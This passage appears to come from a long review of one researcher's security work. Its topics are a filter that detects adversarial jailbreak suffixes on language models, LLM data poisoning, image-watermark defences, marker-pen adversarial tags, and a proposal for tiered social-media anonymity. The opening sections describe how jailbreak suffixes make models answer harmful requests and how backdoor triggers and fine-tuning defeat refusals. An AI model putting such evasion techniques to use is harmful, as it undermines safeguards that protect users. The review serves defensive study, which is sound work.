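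Filtering helps when the harm depends on specialised information that developers can identify in advance. It would do little against two of the three kinds of poisoning in the FAR.AI study, because a model needs no specialised knowledge to criticise Joe Biden, and the insecure code depended on one common programming mistake.

### Filtering malicious endings from prompts

Khachaturov's work on defence deals with attacks on trained models. In one such attack, the attacker adds an adversarial suffix, a string that is often gibberish, to the end of a request so that the model answers instead of refusing. Software can generate these suffixes in bulk. In *Adversarial Suffix Filtering*, Khachaturov and Mullins reasoned that if a model can learn to write them, they must have a pattern that another model can learn to spot.

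Their filter sits in front of the language model and works in four steps:

1. A small model splits the prompt into pieces of about a sentence each. It doesn't rely on punctuation, which suffixes often lack or scramble.
2. A classifier based on BERT, an older and much smaller language model, labels each piece as normal or adversarial.
3. Simple rules correct likely mistakes. If the classifier flags one piece between two normal ones, the filter ignores the flag, because a real suffix comes at the end. It also ignores flags on pieces that contain only the word "question" or "answer".
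4. The filter deletes the flagged pieces and passes on the rest. A developer can instead set it to raise a warning.

Khachaturov and Mullins took about 419,000 suffixes that other researchers had generated and attached each to a harmless instruction. They trained the classifier on about 70% of the suffixes and kept the rest for validation and testing. They tested the whole system on two public collections of harmful requests that they had excluded from training. An attacker got 20 suffixes for each request, and the attack counted as a success if any of them worked.

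| Model under attack | Suffix generator | Success without filter | Success with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | older | 81.1% | 1.8% |
| Llama 2 7B | newer | 93.1% | 4.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | older | 92.1% | 16.9% |
| GPT-4 | newer | 18.4% | 3.9% |

These are large reductions, although the abstract's claim that the filter cuts attack success to "below 4%" isn't true for GPT-3.5. The test is demanding because it allows 20 attempts. If each suffix had an independent 1% chance of working, an attacker with 20 suffixes would succeed about 18% of the time (1 − 0.99²⁰).

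The test was also easy because the suffixes came from the same family of generators as the training examples, so the classifier had seen many like them. Khachaturov and Mullins also tested their filter against two techniques for evading an older kind of filter, which looks for improbable text. On 50 requests to GPT-3.5, their filter cut the success rate of those techniques from about 80% to between 16% and 18%. They did not report testing it against suffixes designed to evade it, which a determined attacker would try next.

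The filter needs little computing power. Its two models have about 387 million parameters between them and use 1.7 GB of graphics memory, and the protected model does no extra work. The effect on ordinary users is less clear. Scores on two tests that require written answers changed by no more than 1.5%. Scores on multiple-choice tests sometimes fell further, by up to 5.1% for Llama 3.1 8B on WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning. Khachaturov and Mullins regard the overall effect as minimal, but a developer whose users write in unusual ways should measure it before using the filter. The filter deleted the entire prompt in 2.9% of the attack tests.

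None of this can repair a poisoned model. When the filter works, it removes the suffix and passes the harmful request to the language model, which then has to refuse. If fine-tuning has removed the model's refusals, the attacker doesn't need a suffix. Khachaturov and Mullins ran into this problem with the Vicuna models, which they left out because the models answered 53.5% of the harmful requests without a suffix. A backdoor trigger can also be ordinary text, such as a year, which the filter isn't designed to delete. Anyone who runs an open-weight model for harmful purposes can also leave the filter out.

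Khachaturov's thesis, *Technical and societal implications of machine learning security*, also describes the copying of watermarks in long conversations as a problem for defenders. A positive watermark test on text from such a conversation is weaker evidence that the watermarked model wrote it.

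## Image manipulation, marker-pen attacks and a proposal on online anonymity

Khachaturov worked on watermarks in pictures four years before he studied them in text. Photographers often print a visible mark across an image to discourage people from reusing it. Inpainting software can remove the mark by filling the area the user selects with a plausible background. *Markpainting* describes a defence that uses adversarial examples. The owner makes small changes to the image's pixels before publishing it, so that inpainting software restores the mark or fills the space with something conspicuous.

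### Steering an inpainting program

An inpainter uses the whole picture to fill a gap, not only the pixels at the gap's edge. If a squirrel's eye is missing, the nearby pixels suggest fur, and only the rest of the animal indicates that an eye belongs there. The picture's owner can therefore influence the filled area by changing pixels far from it.

The owner picks a target picture for the gap and runs the inpainter. Because the inpainter is a neural network, the owner can calculate a gradient, which gives the direction to change each remaining pixel to bring the result closer to the target. The owner moves every pixel a small step in that direction and repeats this 100 times or more. The method looks for the change *η* that minimises

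L(*f*(*I* + *η*), *T*), with no pixel changed by more than *ε*.

Here *I* is the image with an area erased, *f* is the inpainter and *T* is the target. The loss *L* is four times the mean squared difference between the filled area and the target, plus another network's estimate of how different they look to a person. To protect a watermark, the owner uses the original watermarked image as the target.

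A news agency that publishes a photo of a crowd can't know which person a forger will remove. For such cases, the program erases a random rectangle covering 1% to 10% of the image at each of 1,500 steps, so that the changes should work wherever the gap falls. With plain red as the target, removing anyone would leave a red patch. In tests, this version worked much better on some inpainters and images than on others.

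The main test used known gaps, six inpainters, 16 photographs, and plain red, green and blue targets. These are the cuts in average loss, worked out from the paper's results:

| Inpainter | Cut in loss, *ε* = 0.05 | Cut in loss, *ε* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| GMCNN (2018) | 20% | 26% |
| Generative (2018) | 17% | 38% |
| EdgeConnect (2019) | 49% | 79% |
| RFR (2020) | 28% | 67% |
| CRFILL (2020) | 36% | 80% |
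| RN (2020) | 57% | 86% |

Khachaturov and his co-authors highlight Generative, which they call weak, and EdgeConnect, for which they report a 78% cut. They conclude that more advanced inpainters are easier to steer, and the four newer models fit this pattern. But getting the best results lowered image quality. They describe changes of 0.05 as usually invisible, but they used 0.3 to demonstrate a restored watermark on a van Gogh seascape.

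One altered image can target several inpainters. When the researchers targeted all six together, with a budget of 0.3 and 500 steps, they cut the loss by between 25% and 82%. The image's owner needs a copy of each inpainter to do this. Results on other inpainters were inconsistent, but were better when the inpainter shared a design or training data with a targeted one. *Markpainting* describes the protected watermarks as difficult to remove in its abstract, but acknowledges in its discussion section that "although markpainting can be made transferable, it usually is not".

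A forger can also weaken the changes before using the inpainter. In a test on one watermarked picture, JPEG compression, blurring and adjustments to brightness or contrast all substantially reduced the effect. Some of these operations also damage the picture, so the researchers expected forgers to have to work on each image by hand, which would limit large-scale abuse.

### Protection against newer image generators

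Forgers no longer need to do that work by hand. In *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need...*, Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) gave protected images to ordinary image generators with prompts such as "Denoise this image". This removed the protection in eight case studies covering six schemes, which did not include Markpainting. The generators did better than specialised removal tools in the four case studies that compared them.

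Pleimling and colleagues think this works because many generators compress an image, which discards fine detail, and then redraw it using what they have learned about clean pictures. More capable generators removed more of the protection. The team tried two schemes for making protective changes that would survive their attack, and both failed. A photo's owner can protect it only once, before publishing it, so a scheme that works today may fail against a later generator.

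Many current editors also don't need a gap to fill, because they redraw the picture from a written instruction. Researchers have adapted protective changes to these editors, but *Towards Transferable Defense Against Malicious Image Edits* (2025) reports that protected images still often lose their protection against unfamiliar or differently built models. In experiments reported in *MIRAGE* (2026), earlier methods spoiled the edits of a Flux model that the researchers ran themselves. Commercial editors still produced high-quality pictures from protected photos, although they sometimes didn't follow the instruction.

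Shrinking a photo can undo much of its protection. *Protective Perturbations Must Survive the Resize* (2026) measures how much the protection changes the edited picture, with higher scores indicating a greater visual difference and better protection. On three FLUX.2 editors, published methods scored at most 0.097 in the worst case. Averaging over many possible alterations, as Markpainting did for unknown gaps, raised the best of these methods to 0.166–0.192. A new method designed for resizing scored 0.386–0.463.

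*Semantic Mismatch and Perceptual Degradation* (2025) criticises measures that compare edits of protected and unprotected images without checking whether the result follows the instruction. A higher score on such a measure doesn't necessarily mean that the forger failed, because two fakes can look quite different and both deceive people.

Newer defences keep improving. In *SPIN*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) outperformed the other methods they tested on two editors, including for instructions they hadn't used to prepare the protection. But the survey *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (2026) finds no editing protection scheme with sustained evidence from real-world use. For now, someone who publishes a photo shouldn't rely on these defences to stop a determined forger.

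### Lines that a person can draw

Markpainting requires exact control of pixels. In *Human-Producible Adversarial Examples*, Khachaturov and colleagues looked for changes crude enough to make with a marker pen. They settled on a few straight black lines, which they call an adversarial tag. A program works out where to put the lines, and a person copies them. It finds them as follows:

1. Every 100 steps, the program adds 10 random lines to its current set.
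2. It calculates how strongly the classifier's error responds to small movements of each line's endpoints.
3. It keeps the most influential lines, one more than it had before, up to a chosen maximum.
4. Between these rounds, it moves the endpoints to make the classifier less confident in the original label.

People don't copy lines exactly, so a second version of the program allows for mistakes. At each step it usually draws four variants of the lines, with the endpoints shifted at random and a quarter of the drawn pixels erased, and looks for positions that work across all four. On an image 200 pixels wide, an endpoint could move by up to 5 pixels in each direction.

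The researchers tested the method on YOLOv8n-cls, a small image classifier, using 500 ImageNet photographs. When software drew the lines, one line changed the top label in 15.2% of cases, four lines in 54.8%, nine in 81.8% and twelve in 87.8%. They had much less success forcing a particular wrong label, although the result was often close. When they aimed for "tarantula", the classifier might label an image "barn spider".

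They don't report how often randomly placed lines would change the label, so it is hard to tell how much of the effect comes from careful placement rather than from drawing nine thick lines over a photograph.

Four people then copied lines onto printed pictures with a black marker, producing 320 drawings. After printing and scanning, only 65.9% of the unmarked pictures kept their original label. The researchers dropped the rest and counted only cases in which the software's own lines had worked. Among attacks that aimed for any wrong label, the hand-drawn lines succeeded 77.8% of the time with the version that allows for mistakes and 46.2% with the version that does not.

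These percentages come from few drawings. Combined with the paper's breakdown by number of lines, they are consistent with 21 successes out of 27 and 18 out of 39. If the drawings were independent, a gap this large would arise by chance only about 1% of the time, but the same four people made them all. The scanner may also have caused some successes, since the same picture might keep its label in one scan and lose it in another.

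Adding lines made the tags more effective on a computer, but not when people copied them by hand. With the mistake-tolerant version, hand-copied tags of three to seven lines worked every time, while those of eight to twelve lines worked 68.4% of the time. The researchers suspect that people find it hard to copy many lines accurately. A real attacker may therefore do best with a tag that is less effective in computer tests.

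In the last test, four participants put black tape around a paper cup without touching the cup. The classifier had called the cup a beer glass with 87% confidence. With the tape in place, it gave other labels, such as "bucket" and "paintbrush", for every participant. Lines from both versions of the program worked, so this test doesn't show that allowing for mistakes helped.

Khachaturov and colleagues warn that graffiti could make a Tesla change its route, but their experiments are far from showing this. They had full access to one small classifier and tuned each tag to a particular image, while a car's software sees a changing scene from many angles. Still, the cup test makes the basic danger credible, because the attack worked on a real object and people needed no special skill to carry it out.

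In *Adversarial Doodles*, Nara and Matsui (2023) ran a larger drawing trial with curves. They describe their work as the first attack with human-drawn strokes and don't cite the paper on tags. Twenty people copied the curves by hand on computers and tablets. With three curves per image, software fooled a ResNet-50 classifier on 247 of 400 images, and the hand-drawn copies also fooled it on 208 of those. On a second type of classifier, ViT-B/32, the figures were 171 and 131.

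Fewer than 30% of the successful drawings also fooled the other classifier, so an attacker probably needs access to the target model or a close copy. Nara and Matsui did find some patterns that worked on more than one picture. After three small circles made the classifier label a helicopter an "airplane", they drew circles on other helicopter photos and got the same result. They present these as selected examples and give no success rate.

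### Anonymity that depends on audience size

Fake images do more harm when they reach many people, and Khachaturov's most explicit policy proposal concerns that reach. Khachaturov, Schnyder and Mullins (2025) argue in *Governments Should Mandate Tiered Anonymity on Social-Media Platforms* that people with large audiences should have to give up some anonymity. The paper is a retitled version of the June 2025 paper on tiered anonymity. Roxanne Schnyder, of the Institute of Criminology at Cambridge, is joint first author with Khachaturov.

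| Tier | Typical accounts | Obligations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Personal diaries, hobby groups | None beyond ordinary community rules |
| 2 | Niche influencers, local news pages | Give the platform a government identity, which it keeps private; wait briefly before posts appear |
| 3 | National media brands, celebrities | Independent fact-checking before a post spreads widely; a public record of corrections |

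An account's tier depends on its reach score, which could be a weighted sum of its followers, shares and views. Platforms already record these figures. The authors do not specify the weights and describe their thresholds as illustrative. When an account crosses a threshold, the platform would limit its posts until the owner completes the required checks.

The paper gives two incompatible rules for sudden fame. One moves an account up as soon as a single post crosses the threshold, so someone could lose their anonymity over a popular joke. The other measures reach over a period such as three months to avoid reacting to isolated spikes. Under that rule, a new account could spread a deepfake to millions before its score rose enough to move it up.

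The proposal also does little about large groups of small accounts. If Tier 2 started at 10,000 followers, someone running 200 accounts with 5,000 followers each could reach up to a million people without identifying themselves. This is a serious gap, since Khachaturov and colleagues themselves warn that networks of AI-run accounts could blend into online communities.

Part of their evidence for that danger is a University of Zurich experiment on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people ask others to challenge their opinions. They report that machine-written arguments there were three to six times more persuasive than human posts. The experimenters hadn't told users they were debating a machine. After the forum's moderators complained publicly in April 2025, the university said the researchers had decided not to publish the results, so the figure comes from an unpublished draft. The general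 point doesn't depend on that figure, because the proposal also cites a 2025 study by Schoenegger and colleagues, who found language models more persuasive than people paid to persuade.

### What Reddit's rules show

The main evidence that tiers could work comes from Reddit, where about 60,000 volunteers moderate more than 100,000 active communities. Khachaturov and colleagues cite earlier research showing that larger communities tend to add more rules and stricter ones. Some communities require a minimum account age or karma, a score based on other users' votes. Others hold posts for approval, and one asked members for photographs of their skin to deter impersonation.

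This shows that moderators of large communities find such barriers useful and that many users put up with them, but not that the barriers reduce falsehood. Larger communities may add rules because they attract more spam and arguments, so a fair test would compare similar communities with and without the barriers.

Reddit's karma minimums restrict newcomers but not popular users, whereas tiered anonymity would put the heaviest duties on popular users. Karma also doesn't reveal anyone's legal identity. The Reddit evidence therefore supports slowing some posts down more than it supports collecting identity documents.

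### The legal route

Khachaturov and colleagues want to build on existing law. The EU's Digital Services Act already makes online marketplaces verify traders and places extra duties on very large platforms. The UK's Online Safety Act requires the largest services to offer adults identity verification, and the authors would make verification compulsory for users above a certain reach. Both laws are only partial precedents, since neither requires ordinary users to identify themselves once they reach a large audience.

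The proposal is harder to apply in the United States because the constitution protects anonymous speech. It would let platforms there keep their full legal immunity for users' posts only if they adopted the tiers. The proposal argues that this could survive in court because rules based on reach don't depend on what a post says. That argument works for Tier 2, but the Tier 3 fact-checks do depend on content because they apply to political, health and financial claims.

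### Objections

The most obvious objection is that identity rules endanger people who have good reason to hide. Khachaturov and colleagues reply that small accounts would stay anonymous and that platforms would encrypt identity records, log access to them and eventually delete them. They also say the system can protect whistleblowers and journalists, but don't explain how. Tier 2 would cover dissidents with large followings, and a database of such people would attract hackers and governments.

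They expect platforms to complain about costs and some users to leave for less regulated services. In response, they propose making compliance a condition of access to large markets, with help from app stores and advertising standards.

A more basic objection is that people lie under their own names. *Anonymity, Identity, and Lies*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, argues that real names can make misinformation worse. In a polarised setting, people gain status with their own side by expressing outrage, and a real name lets them take credit for it. The essay also notes that Reddit and 4chan both allow anonymity but have very different cultures, which it attributes largely to moderation and community norms.

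Its evidence on newspaper comments is mixed. One study of 11 newspapers found that over 53% of anonymous comments were uncivil, compared with 28.7% of named ones. Another compared *The New York Times* with *The Washington Post* and found that the choice of newspaper mattered much more than anonymity. Most of this research measures rudeness, which is a poor proxy for falsehood.

The essay deals with names that other users can see and explicitly leaves aside whether the authorities can trace a speaker. Tier 2 would keep names private, so it wouldn't give people the public credit that is the essay's concern. It might still deter someone who fears prosecution. It would do less about false but legal posts, since a court would have no reason to ask for the name.

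South Korea has tried something closer to Tier 2. Khachaturov and colleagues describe its real-name law as a blanket rule, which the Constitutional Court struck down in 2012 for violating freedom of expression, and cite research finding that it had no measurable effect on online harm. They argue that their own plan avoids the law's faults by exempting small accounts. But the Korean law, which took effect in 2007, applied only to websites with large audiences, and users could post under nicknames once a site had verified them. It covered far more people than Tier 2 would, but it also relied on private verification. Its failure is therefore stronger evidence against Tier 2 than they acknowledge.
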